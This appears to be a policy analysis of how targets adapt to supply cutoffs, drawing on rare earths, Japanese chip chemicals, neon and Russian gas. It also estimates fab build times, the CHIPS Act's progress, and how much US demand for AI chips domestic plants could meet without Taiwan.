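Processing is harder to move than mining because of the chemistry. Refining was the toughest bottleneck in Japan's new supply chain, according to The New York Times' *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*. The Australian company Lynas built a separation plant in Malaysia to do it. Separation produces large volumes of acidic waste and thousands of tonnes of low-level radioactive residue, and the plant faced months of delays in 2011 and 2012. Malaysia had approved the project in 2007, but the plant didn't begin supplying light rare earths until 2012 or 2013, depending on the account. China also has the only developed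 deposits of the type of clay that is the cheapest source of heavy rare earths.

The other obstacle was the price. By the time new suppliers were ready to sell, buyers had learned to use less and China was easing its restrictions. Molycorp reopened Mountain Pass but went bankrupt in 2015, and the mine didn't resume production until 2018, under a new owner with a Chinese minority shareholder. Lynas survived because Japan's state-backed minerals agency helped rescue it. The adjustments that protected buyers in the first few years took away the customers that new refineries needed. To end its dependence and not just get through the crisis, a target probably has to keep paying for expensive plants after the shortage ends.

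Japan is still adapting its supply of heavy rare earths more than 15 years after the trawler incident. Sojitz, the Japanese trading house that invested in Lynas, began importing an ingredient for heat-resistant magnets only in October 2025. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Lynas agreed in March 2026, after China had tightened its controls again, to reserve 75% of its heavy rare-earth oxide production for Japan.

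### Japan's controls on chip chemicals for South Korea

In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea. These were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive film used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used mainly in displays. Japan reportedly held around 90% of the market for all three (EY, 2019). Kim (2019) reported in *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea* that the first approval for hydrogen fluoride took about two months. Japan relaxed the rules for photoresist in December 2019 and lifted all the controls in June 2023.

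*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) compared South Korea's imports in the 18 months before the announcement with those in the 18 months after.

| Chemical | Japan's share of imports, before | After | Value of imports from Japan in July 2019 (average before = 100) | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 93.6% | 93.8% | 192 | 110 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 44.6% | 39.9% | 109 | 83 |
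| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.8% | 10.9% | 17 | 12 |

After the same announcement, South Korean firms bought as much Japanese photoresist as they could while it was still available, but switched to other suppliers for hydrogen fluoride. Japan had supplied nearly all of their photoresist and less than half of their hydrogen fluoride. In Kim's model, firms weigh these two responses, and Japan's initial share of supply is enough to predict which one they choose.

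South Korea's switch away from Japanese hydrogen fluoride was fast and lasting. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) compares Japan's exports of the chemical to South Korea with its exports to other countries and of other products. It estimates a fall of 96.8% in the first three months, with the effect still visible in 2021. Imports from Taiwan and the United States rose. According to ETNews, the South Korean company Soulbrain doubled its planned output of the high-purity liquid, and SK Materials managed to produce the gas. Most customers didn't come back when Japanese supplies became easier to get again. Japan's share recovered only to 14.0% between July 2020 and May 2021, according to Daum News' *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board*. On the logarithmic measure, Japan lost nearly three-quarters of its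 leverage over hydrogen fluoride in less than two years.

Photoresist is a more worrying case for a target. The controls covered only specialised grades, chiefly the kind used in EUV lithography. These make up less than 1% of the customs category by weight, so the shares in the table are a poor guide to trade in the controlled grades. The value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose tenfold, which Makioka and Zhang interpret as successful substitution. But the Belgian supplier was a joint venture of the Japanese company JSR, and Kim notes that Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time. Samsung secured six to ten months' supply this way. Buying through Belgium avoided the paperwork the controls required, but it would have been little protection if Japan had been determined to stop its firms from supplying South Korea.

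For polyimide, as for lithography, the share depends on how broadly one defines the product. Each source uses a different customs category, so Japan's share before the dispute ranges from 21% in Makioka and Zhang's data to 44.6% in Kim's and 93.0% in the figures Daum News reports.

Chip production seems to have suffered little. South Korean chip exports dipped in late 2019, but the memory market was weak at the time. Japan kept approving shipments, so this was mostly a test of how firms respond to the threat of a cutoff.

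### Ukrainian neon and Russian gas

The loss of Ukrainian neon was one of two more abrupt cutoffs in 2022. Before Russia's invasion, Ukraine supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon, which is used in the lasers of DUV lithography machines. The country's two main producers stopped work within weeks, and prices rose several-fold. Chipmakers had stocks, and many had learned to recycle neon after prices jumped in 2014. Steelworks can capture the gas as a by-product of making oxygen, so producers in China and South Korea could expand without new technology. No major fab is known to have closed for lack of neon.

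Germany had bought about 55% of its imported gas from Russia. Early in the war, industry leaders warned that a cutoff would halt production across the economy, while a group of economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann predicted a loss of 0.5% to 3% of GDP. Russia stopped pipeline deliveries through Nord Stream at the end of August. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), who belonged to the more optimistic camp, found that Germany replaced much of the gas from other countries, cut its consumption by about 20%, and had only a mild recession that winter.

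Germany adapted partly because firms could import products that take a lot of gas to make, such as ammonia, instead of importing the gas. A country that loses access to chipmaking machines could likewise import finished chips, unless the same coalition withholds those too. Germany was also helped by a mild winter, heavy government spending on relief, and a cutoff that came in stages, which left time to fill storage. Output in energy-intensive industries still fell sharply.

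### Do sanctions lose force with time?

Case studies can't settle whether leverage generally fades, and the statistical evidence on sanctions is hard to interpret. Successful sanctions tend to be shorter than failed ones, but we would expect that even if the pressure never weakened, because sanctions usually end when the target gives in.

Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2013), in *Potential Early Phase Success and Ultimate Failure of Economic Sanctions*, tried to estimate directly how the effects of sanctions on Iran change over time. They used annual data from 1959 to 2006 and a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its own past values and those of the other variables. They then simulated a sudden loss of oil and gas revenue, such as a boycott would cause, and followed its effects on the economy and on a score for how democratic the government was. The pressure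 towards democracy was significant for about two years and reversed after six or seven, as the economy adjusted.

Those numbers deserve limited weight. The model uses fewer than 50 yearly observations, which include a revolution and a long war, and it simulates a fall in revenue instead of measuring actual sanctions. In a stable model of this type, the effects of a one-off shock always fade eventually, so only the timing is informative. An oil boycott also differs from a chokepoint cutoff because it deprives the target of a market rather than an input.

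*The Impact of UN and US Economic Sanctions on GDP Growth* (Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2015) found longer-lasting harm. It compared growth in many countries with and without sanctions and found that United Nations sanctions depressed growth for about ten years. Countries under UN sanctions often also have wars or political crises, so the estimate may include damage from those. But broad sanctions by many states leave few alternative suppliers, so their effects would plausibly last longer than those of sanctions by one country.

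### What fast adaptation had in common

| Episode | Share controlled | First adjustment that helped | Worst of the shortage | Time to new supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths, 2010 | 98% of mine output | Using less | One to two years | Two to three years for light rare earths, about 15 for some heavy ones |
| Hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | 43% of South Korea's imports | Other suppliers | About two months | Under a year |
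| EUV photoresist, 2019 | Probably about 90% | Stockpiling, purchases through Belgium | A few months | Little sign of it by 2021 |
| Neon, 2022 | About half of chip-grade supply | Stocks and recycling | Months | One to two years |
| Russian gas to Germany, 2022 | About 55% of imports | Other suppliers, using less | One winter | About a year |

The durations are approximate, and the holder's share doesn't explain all the differences between them. Adaptation was fastest where other producers already made the input and could expand output, as with hydrogen fluoride and gas. It was also faster when production took few steps. Purifying neon is demanding, but it takes far fewer steps than separating the 17 rare earths, which are nearly identical chemically, and disposing of the radioactive waste.

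Needing only a small amount of an input made a cutoff easier to withstand but could slow the development of new supply. Buyers can afford a very high price for a small amount, and a few shipments or a modest stockpile can last them a long time. But a small market gives investors little reason to build a new plant, which is one reason China still dominated rare-earth processing more than a decade after the 2010 crisis.

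## How long a leading-edge chip plant takes to build

South Korean chipmakers replaced most of their Japanese hydrogen fluoride within a year because plants elsewhere already made it. A country that lost access to TSMC's leading-edge chips would find little spare capacity anywhere, so it would have to wait for new fabs. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, with "no shortcuts", according to the industry site SemiWiki. Wei was answering a question about Elon Musk's plan to build chips, and TSMC gains if rivals think its business is hard to enter. But most recent plants outside Asia have taken at least the three to five years he described. His estimate also assumes that the builder already knows how to make the chips.

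### From an empty site to the first wafers

| Stage | Rough duration | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Site, design and permits | 6 months before construction starts in Taiwan, 14 in the United States | Design and later permits continue during construction |
| Building and cleanroom | 13 months in Taiwan, 24 in the United States | Tool orders, staff training |
| Ordering tools | Probably a year or more for the scarcest | Construction |
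| Installing tools and running the first wafers | About 9 months | Fitting out the rest of the cleanroom |
| Customer qualification | Probably several months to a year | Early production |
| Climb to full output and good yield | 1 to 2 years | Qualification of further products |

The first two rows come from Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The last row is Wei's estimate. Chipmakers publish little about tool orders and qualification, so those two durations are the least certain.

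A site needs stable ground, a lot of water and power, and room nearby for suppliers of gases and chemicals. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day. In the United States, permits for a large project can take 12 to 18 months, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. But construction can start before permitting ends. In Exyte's American schedule, it starts in month 14, while design and permits can continue until month 20.

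The cleanroom, where filters keep dust off the wafers, is the hardest part of the plant to build. Exyte describes a typical large fab as having 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and about 2,000 production tools. Each tool needs around 50 connections for supplies such as power, gases and chemicals, or about 100,000 in all. The structure costs $4 billion to $6 billion out of a total of more than $20 billion, and most of the rest goes on tools.

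Companies order tools while the building goes up, so the wait for them delays the plant only if it lasts longer than construction. Installation can't start until at least part of the cleanroom is ready. For its second Arizona fab, TSMC originally planned to move tools in by the end of March 2026 and start risk production by the end of that year, according to TweakTown's *TSMC to begin construction on 3rd fab in Arizona in mid-2025*. Risk production means making early wafers that a customer orders before the line is fully proven. The plan allowed about nine months between the first tools and the first saleable wafers.

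### From the first wafers to useful output

A new line produces many faulty chips. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random, and the share of chips that escape them is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose that a new line has 0.5 defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre then has a yield of 61%, but a large AI processor of 8 square centimetres has a yield of only 2%. If engineers reduce the defects to 0.1 per square centimetre, the yields rise to 90% and 45%. Real AI processors do better than this because designers include spare circuits and sell chips with some parts switched off. Still, a new fab can probably supply phone makers well before it can supply AI companies at a reasonable cost.

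Engineers reduce defects by changing the process, running more wafers and measuring the result. If each full run takes three months, four successive corrections take a year, however much money the company has. Engineers can save time by testing a few steps separately and running many experiments at once, but they often can't choose the next experiment until they see the results of the last one.

Customers also have to test their own designs on the new line, even if another fab already makes the same chip. TSMC has told investors that its processes have become so complex that it now works with customers at least two to three years before production. A country that suddenly needed a new fab would therefore also need chip designs ready for it.

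TSMC's first Arizona fab shows how long the last stage can take. It began high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, with a yield TSMC described as comparable to that of its Taiwanese fabs. But *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) described the fab as still ramping up production in July 2026. The Wikipedia article *TSMC Arizona* puts its initial output at 10,000 wafers a month, against a planned 30,000. The start of volume production therefore ends the shortage only for the first few customers.

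### Why construction times differ between countries

VerWey studied 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. The table shows the regional averages in months alongside Exyte's figures from 2025.

| Region | Construction start to production, 1990–2020 (VerWey) | Construction alone, 2025 (Exyte) | Permits, design and construction, 2025 (Exyte) |
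|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 months | – | – |
| South Korea | 20 | – | – |
| Taiwan | 21 | 13 months | 19 months |
| Europe (with the Middle East in VerWey's data) | 23 | 24 | 34 |
| China | 23 | – | – |
| Americas (United States only in Exyte's data) | 24 | 24 | 38 |
| Southeast Asia (Singapore and Malaysia in Exyte's data) | 26 | 16 | 23 |

The regions look similar over the whole 30 years partly because the US average combines faster construction early in the period with slower construction later. American fabs took an average of 22 months to build in the 1990s and 30 months in the 2010s, while the number of new projects fell from 55 to 22. China's average in the 2010s was 22 months, so slow construction probably isn't what holds back its chip industry.

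VerWey's averages are probably too short for a leading-edge fab today. The data cover plants of every technology generation, and only those that had started production by December 2020, so they omit stalled and abandoned projects. They also leave out the time before construction and the ramp-up to full output. On the other hand, VerWey excludes expansions of existing fabs, which can be quicker because the site already has power, water and staff.

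The two sets of figures also measure different things. TechSpot describes Exyte's 38 months as the time from permitting and design to the start of wafer production, but 13 months of construction in Taiwan seems too short to include installing and testing all the tools. Adding the nine months TSMC planned for that work in Arizona gives 22 months, close to VerWey's 21 for Taiwan. Exyte's figures are therefore probably a better measure of how long it takes to put up the building than of how long it takes to get a plant working.

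Exyte attributes the difference mainly to permits, working hours and experience. Taiwanese crews build around the clock, which is uncommon in America and Europe, and they know the work well enough to need fewer detailed drawings. American companies had gone more than 20 years without large-scale fab construction, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, and few builders there had the necessary experience. Singapore has saved time by preparing industrial estates with roads, power and, in some buildings, chilled water and gas supplies before any chipmaker arrives.

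Governments can remove some causes of delay quickly. VerWey warned that federal subsidies might trigger environmental reviews, which averaged 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018. The United States has since exempted certain fabs from those reviews. It is harder to create experienced crews by law, because crews get that experience only by building fabs.

### The record of recent plants

| Plant | Announced | Groundbreaking | First production | Volume production | Slippage from the original target |
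|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona 1 (4 nm) | May 2020 | April 2021 | 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Little in the end |
| TSMC Arizona 2 (3 nm) | December 2022 | 2022 | 2027, planned | Second half of 2027, planned | About a year |
| TSMC Arizona 3 (2 nm and A16) | April 2024 | April 2025 | No date given | By the end of the decade, planned | None announced |
| TSMC Kumamoto 1 (older processes) | November 2021 | April 2022 | 2024 | End of 2024 | None |
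| Samsung Taylor 1 (2 nm) | November 2021 | 2022 | December 2026, planned | Early 2027, planned | More than two years |
| Intel Ohio 1 | January 2022 | September 2022 | 2030 or 2031, planned | No date given | Five to six years |
| Rapidus Hokkaido (2 nm) | February 2023 | September 2023 | Pilot line, April 2025 | October 2027 to March 2028, planned | AI chips now due in April 2028 or later |

Process names, such as 4 nm or A16, identify generations of technology and don't measure any particular part of the chip. Among the nanometer names, smaller numbers mean newer generations, and A16 comes after 2 nm.

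TSMC took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to volume production at its first Arizona fab, and about two years and eight months at its fab in Kumamoto, Japan. The Kumamoto fab makes older and simpler chips, so the two times aren't directly comparable. In 2023 TSMC postponed the start of production in Arizona by a year, to 2025, and blamed a shortage of skilled workers to install equipment. It then recovered most of the lost time.

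A chip plant can still be years from volume production when its building is finished, as TSMC's second Arizona fab shows. Builders raised the last steel beam in February 2024, according to GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab* (2024). By April 2025, Wei had told investors that construction was finished, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps Up Overseas Expansion* (2025). In July 2026, Chen reported that the tools would not arrive until that year's fourth quarter, at least two quarters later than previously planned. TSMC still aims for volume production in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That leaves about a year at most between the tools' arrival and volume production, a step Wei usually expects to take longer, so another delay wouldn't be surprising. TSMC began work on its fifth Arizona fab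 on December 4, 2026, without giving a production date.

Samsung originally planned to start production in Taylor, Texas, in the second half of 2024. TrendForce attributed an early delay to the lack of subsidies, but Samsung also lacked customers until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in 2025. All of the plant's planned capacity now has buyers. *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported in September 2026 that production had begun. That was probably premature, since in November *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (Free Press Journal, 2026) gave a later date. *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports that operations are expected to begin by the end of the year, with full-scale production in early 2027.

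Intel chose to slow construction in Ohio. It moved the start of production from 2025 to 2027 and then to 2030 or 2031, according to the construction magazine ENR. Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel delays $100 billion Ohio chipmaking site to next decade* that Intel wanted to match its spending to the market and said it could speed up again if necessary. In August 2026 Intel still planned to finish the first fab by 2031 but wouldn't disclose how much of the campus it had completed, according to WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026).

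The delays in Ohio and Taylor are therefore poor evidence of how fast a company could build during a cutoff, when buyers would take everything it made. They are more relevant to the period before a cutoff, when companies that a state relies on to build spare capacity may stop building if customers don't appear, much as new rare-earth mines struggled once prices fell.

### Copying a process and developing one

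TSMC already made 4 nm chips in Taiwan when it opened its first Arizona fab. It could bring the same types of tools, the same settings for hundreds of steps, and engineers who had seen most of the likely problems. As a result, a new workforce could start volume production with yields close to Taiwan's. But a plant that copies an existing one usually runs an older process. TSMC began volume production of 3 nm chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before its target for Arizona.

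Rapidus is the best current test of what a newcomer can do. The Japanese government backed its creation in 2022, and the company licensed a 2 nm process from IBM, which had developed it in a laboratory but had no fab for volume production. Rapidus broke ground in September 2023 and started its pilot line in April 2025, about 19 months later, which is as quick as the average Japanese fab in VerWey's data. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had EUV lithography running and a 2 nm prototype, but no customer had committed to buying in volume.

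Rapidus's difficulties came after construction. It hadn't made working SRAM cells by November 2026, though its schedule required them by the summer, according to AiSeek's *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (2026). SRAM is the fast memory inside a processor, and its tiny, densely packed cells are an early test of whether a manufacturing process works. AiSeek relies on anonymous accounts in other outlets, and Rapidus says it is keeping its mass-production target, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026).

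The evidence of delay is firmer for AI chips. Rapidus had planned to start making standard chips and high-performance AI chips at the same time. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that it now plans to make the AI chips no earlier than the fiscal year that begins in April 2028. The process design kit for those chips, which is more complex, isn't ready. Customers need the rules and component models in this kit to design a chip for a particular process. Until they have it, they can't finish the designs that Rapidus needs to fill its fab.

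Even if Rapidus meets the new schedule, it will start volume production of AI chips more than five and a half years after its founding. It had a licensed process, billions of dollars in public money and unrestricted access to the coalition's tools. A newcomer without those advantages would almost certainly need longer. Experienced chipmakers can also fall behind on a new process. Intel brought its 10 nm generation into volume production about three years late.

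A target with a company like TSMC on its side therefore waits about three to four years from groundbreaking for the first substantial new supply. Six years is an optimistic estimate for a target that has to create such a company.

### What an emergency effort could shorten

A government could save the most time before the tools arrive. Exyte's figures imply that the United States would save 19 months if it matched Taiwan's speed on permits and construction. With a site and permits ready in advance, a builder might finish the building in 13 to 16 months and run the first wafers nine months later. Adding Wei's one to two years for the ramp gives roughly three to four years to full output, compared with Wei's normal range of three to five.

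During the AI boom, American customers pressed TSMC to speed up its second Arizona fab, and in January 2026 the company moved volume production forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). These customers were some of the world's richest companies, competing for chips they badly needed, and they gained between a few months and a year and a half. A government in an emergency could go further by suspending rules or taking tools from other buyers, but it would face the same delays in getting the manufacturing process to work.

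Having a finished, empty building saves more time, and could cut a country's wait to between one and two years. TSMC plans to reach volume production in its second Arizona fab about a year after the tools arrive. Samsung expects to reach it in Taylor about a year and a half after signing its contract with Tesla. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* reports that Intel began installing the tools in October 2026 and expects mass production by late 2028, about two years later. A spare building costs much less than a spare fab, but it is useful only if the tools to fill it are available.

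At its 2025 rate, ASML produces 48 EUV machines a year, enough to equip two to five large fabs if each needs 10 to 20, which is a plausible range. Existing customers have already ordered many of the machines due for delivery. The coalition could send these to a more urgent project, but another fab would then go without. An emergency programme could therefore speed up one plant much more than it could speed up ten at once.

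Trained staff would be scarce too. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help install equipment in Arizona, and several of its Taiwanese suppliers planned to set up nearby. That help might not be available in a war or blockade that cut off Taiwan. Workers could train at existing fabs while builders built the new one, but only if those fabs could spare people to teach them.

Power is probably easier to secure. VerWey's study compares a leading-edge fab's yearly electricity use to that of 50,000 homes. The supply also has to be steady. A grid failure in Texas in February 2021 shut chip factories for several weeks and cost Samsung more than $270 million. New fabs now compete with AI data centres for grid connections, but a government could put a fab at the front of the queue or choose a site that already has a strong connection.

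## How far the CHIPS Act has reduced dependence on Taiwan

The United States has spent four years paying companies to build more fabs, which would give an emergency building programme more to start from. Taiwan belongs to the coalition, so Washington has little reason to fear that Taipei will withhold chips, but a Chinese blockade or invasion would stop the supply. China would then have leverage over an input it can't make itself. How much leverage it had would depend on how much of Taiwan's output plants elsewhere could replace.

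### What the act offers and how much it has paid

The CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, provided $39 billion to help companies build or expand chip plants in the United States and $11 billion for research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), the Commerce Department pays grants in instalments as a project reaches milestones. It can also use up to $6 billion of the $39 billion to support loans and loan guarantees. Companies can also claim a tax credit for what they spend on chip plants and equipment. The credit was originally 25% of that spending, and Congress raised it to 35% in 2025.

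The tax credit may well be the larger subsidy for a leading-edge fab. It is worth up to $7 billion on a $20 billion plant, not much less than Intel's $7.9 billion grant for six projects. A company has to begin construction before December 31, 2026 to qualify, which may help explain why TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4.

Commerce announced the first final CHIPS Act grant award in September 2024, more than two years after the act became law. By mid-July 2026 it had awarded about $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies for 49 projects, or 89% of the money available, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Semiconductors* (2026). Three companies had also received $6.8 billion in loans.

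Commerce had paid out only $13.1 billion of the grants by April 2026. Intel received $7.865 billion of that, and all the other companies together received about $5.2 billion. Companies get the money after they do the work, so the low total doesn't mean that most projects are failing. They had completed 24 milestones by their contractual deadlines, and only nine of the 125 still in progress were behind their expected dates.

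### How policy has changed since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act and argued that tariffs would bring in more fabs. His administration kept the grants but renegotiated some of them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that a federal award should cover 4% or less of a project's cost. TSMC and Micron met that standard by promising to invest more, and neither gave up any of its grant. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly cancelled or reduced.

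Intel's terms changed in August 2025, when the government took 9.9% of the company in return for $8.9 billion in funding, most of which it had already awarded as grants. The stake was worth about $44.6 billion by July 2026. But the government also removed the remaining milestones from Intel's award, so it lost a means of pressing Intel to build on time. GAO reports that Commerce treated all six projects as complete once Intel had spent enough money, and that Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones. The Ohio site therefore counts as complete, although its first fab is still years from production.

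Commerce also cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion, nearly all of it for a national semiconductor research centre. Much of the later money has gone to other fields, often in exchange for shares. *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026) describes awards to five companies. *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (Evertiq, 2026) covers four more, for power chips and materials, and *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (NIST, 2026) reports up to $38 million for another quantum-computing company. These awards don't pay for plants that make AI processors.

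In January 2026, the administration put a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced chips. It exempted chips for American data centres, so the duty gave most AI companies little reason to change suppliers. That month it also announced a deal in which Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States and Taiwan would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, the United States would cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. A company building an American fab could import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned output free of chip duties during construction, falling to 1.5 times once the fab was finished.

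### The American share of leading-edge chips

| Year | American share of leading-edge logic capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0% | Industry estimate, processes below 10 nm |
| 2026 | Roughly 5–10% | Estimate from Arizona's output |
| 2028 | Roughly 10–15% | Estimate, if plants due to start production in 2027 do so |
| 2030 | 20–22% | Commerce Department projection from 2024, TrendForce forecast from 2025 |
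| 2032 | 28% | Industry forecast from 2024 |

Logic chips process data, while memory chips store it. The 2022 and 2032 figures come from a study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, as summarised by Converge Digest. The 2026 estimate assumes that TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month out of a world total of 350,000 to 400,000, and that Intel's newest process adds a little. The 2028 estimate assumes about 60,000 American wafers out of roughly 500,000. Neither world total is official, so the ranges could easily be off by a few percentage points.

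The forecasts also define leading-edge differently. *US on track for 22% of advanced node manufacturing by 2030* (2025) reports a TrendForce forecast that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity will fall from 71% in 2021 to 58% in 2030. TrendForce has usually counted 16 nm and newer processes as advanced, including some that are too old for the best AI processors. A later TrendForce forecast, reported by SemiMedia, lowers Taiwan's 2030 share to about 55%. In both forecasts, Taiwan still has more than half of the world's advanced capacity eight years after the act.

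The 2024 forecasts could turn out nearly right, but partly for the wrong reasons. Since then, Intel and Samsung have further delayed their new American fabs, and Micron has moved the opening of its first New York memory fab from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030. TSMC, however, has expanded its plans. Its web page *TSMC Arizona* describes an investment that has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. Even before the latest expansion, the plans included six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. The United States is therefore becoming less dependent on production in Taiwan, but it depends more on TSMC than the forecasters probably expected.

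### One AI processor's route through Arizona

In October 2025 NVIDIA and TSMC showed the first Arizona-made wafer for Blackwell, NVIDIA's main AI processor at the time. The wafer had arrived as a blank silicon disc, a product in which Japanese firms lead the market. TSMC printed and etched the circuits in Phoenix over several months, using Dutch, American and Japanese machines.

The finished wafer still needed packaging to become a usable processor. A Blackwell processor consists of two large pieces of silicon and eight stacks of HBM, which TSMC joins in Taiwan using its CoWoS method. In April 2026 SemiMedia reported that chips made in Arizona for NVIDIA and Apple still mostly went to Taiwan for packaging. So in a blockade, the Arizona fab could produce wafers, but nobody in the United States could turn them into the intended product.

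| Step | Where most of it happens now | Planned American replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Blank silicon wafers | Japan, Taiwan and others | GlobalWafers plant in Texas, open since 2025 |
| Printing the processor's circuits | Arizona, for some chips | Already running |
| HBM | South Korea | SK Hynix stacking plant in Indiana, planned for 2028 |
| Package substrate and its insulating film | Japan and Taiwan | No firm date for large-scale supply |
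| CoWoS packaging | Taiwan | Amkor, early 2028; TSMC, before 2029 |

Packaging is the most serious gap because Taiwan does most of it. Nellis and Cherney reported for Reuters that TSMC has started building its first packaging plant in Arizona and wants to offer CoWoS packaging there before 2029. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fast-Tracks U.S. Packaging Plants for 2H26 Construction, 2028 Production* (2025) gives a consistent timeline, so the target has held for at least several months. Amkor, an American packaging company, aims to finish its Arizona plant by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028.

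Other firms may not be able to make the largest packages before then. TSMC is already mass-producing packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that he believed no other company could do so. TSMC is also developing packages nine and 14 times that area, according to the earnings call transcript in *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026).

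Federal research money was supposed to help close the packaging gap. In January 2025 the Commerce Department awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University for work on substrates and packaging. The department terminated one award in April 2026 and was still deciding what to do with the other two in July, according to GAO.

HBM looks safer, because South Korea could keep making it during a crisis confined to Taiwan. But *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of each memory stack, among the products that use TSMC's 3 nm process. Losing Taiwan's output could therefore interrupt production of some of the newest Korean memory too. The plant in Indiana wouldn't solve this, since it will stack memory chips from South Korea.

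### What American plants could supply without Taiwan

No published figure directly gives the share of American demand for AI processors that domestic plants could meet if Taiwanese supply stopped, but a rough estimate is possible.

Demand is the most uncertain part of the estimate. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, or about 40,000 wafers a month if the world made 330,000 a month. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei forecast that revenue from AI accelerators would grow at an annual rate in the mid-to-high fifties percent from 2024 to 2029. The number of wafers should grow more slowly because newer wafers cost more, so the estimate uses 45% a year and extends that rate to 2030. It also assumes that American buyers account for three-quarters of demand.

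The 2027 estimate includes only TSMC's first Arizona fab, running at its planned 30,000 wafers a month. The second fab will start too late in the year to add much. Samsung and Intel use different processes, so moving a TSMC design to either would probably take two years or more. The 2030 estimate adds a second TSMC fab of the same size, half the capacity of a third fab, and 15,000 wafers a month from Samsung and Intel. In both scenarios, the government assigns two-thirds of the wafers to AI processors and leaves the rest for phones, weapons and ordinary server chips.

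The packaging figures are guesses. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but customers would have to redesign their packages to use it, so the estimate for 2027 is only 5,000 wafers a month. The estimate for 2030 assumes that Amkor, TSMC and Intel can package two-thirds of the wafers assigned to AI.

| Wafers per month | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| World demand for AI processors | 84,000 | 256,000 |
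| American demand | 63,000 | 192,000 |
| Usable output of American fabs | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Assigned to AI processors | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Share of American demand before packaging | 32% | 31% |
| Wafers that American plants could package | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of American demand after packaging | 8% | 21% |

American fabs triple their output between the two years, but demand also triples, so the share of it they could meet before packaging stays about the same. All of the improvement comes from packaging. A few packaging plants, which cost much less than fabs, may therefore do more for American security this decade than another fab.

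The 2030 result is sensitive to the assumptions. If demand for wafers grows by only 25% a year after 2027, domestic plants could meet about a third of it. If TSMC's third fab is late and Samsung and Intel contribute nothing, the figure falls to 14%. Even if every usable American wafer went to AI and could be packaged in the United States, the plants would meet less than half of demand.

The estimate is also generous. It assumes that the Arizona fabs would run normally without engineers, spare parts or other help from Taiwan, and that HBM and substrates would keep arriving. It counts a 4 nm wafer as equal to a 3 nm one, although many of the AI processors customers want in 2027 will need the newer process. On the other hand, it covers only domestic plants, so it leaves out chips that the American government could probably persuade Samsung to send from South Korea.

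### Whether the frontier is moving

Supporters of the act can cite TSMC's first Arizona fab, where yields are close to Taiwan's despite earlier worries that American workers couldn't run a leading-edge plant well. TSMC also plans to put around 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and newer processes in Arizona eventually, though it hasn't said when. McKinsey's *FDI fuels chip shift* suggests that foreign investment could make the United States the second-largest producer of leading-edge chips by the early 2030s.

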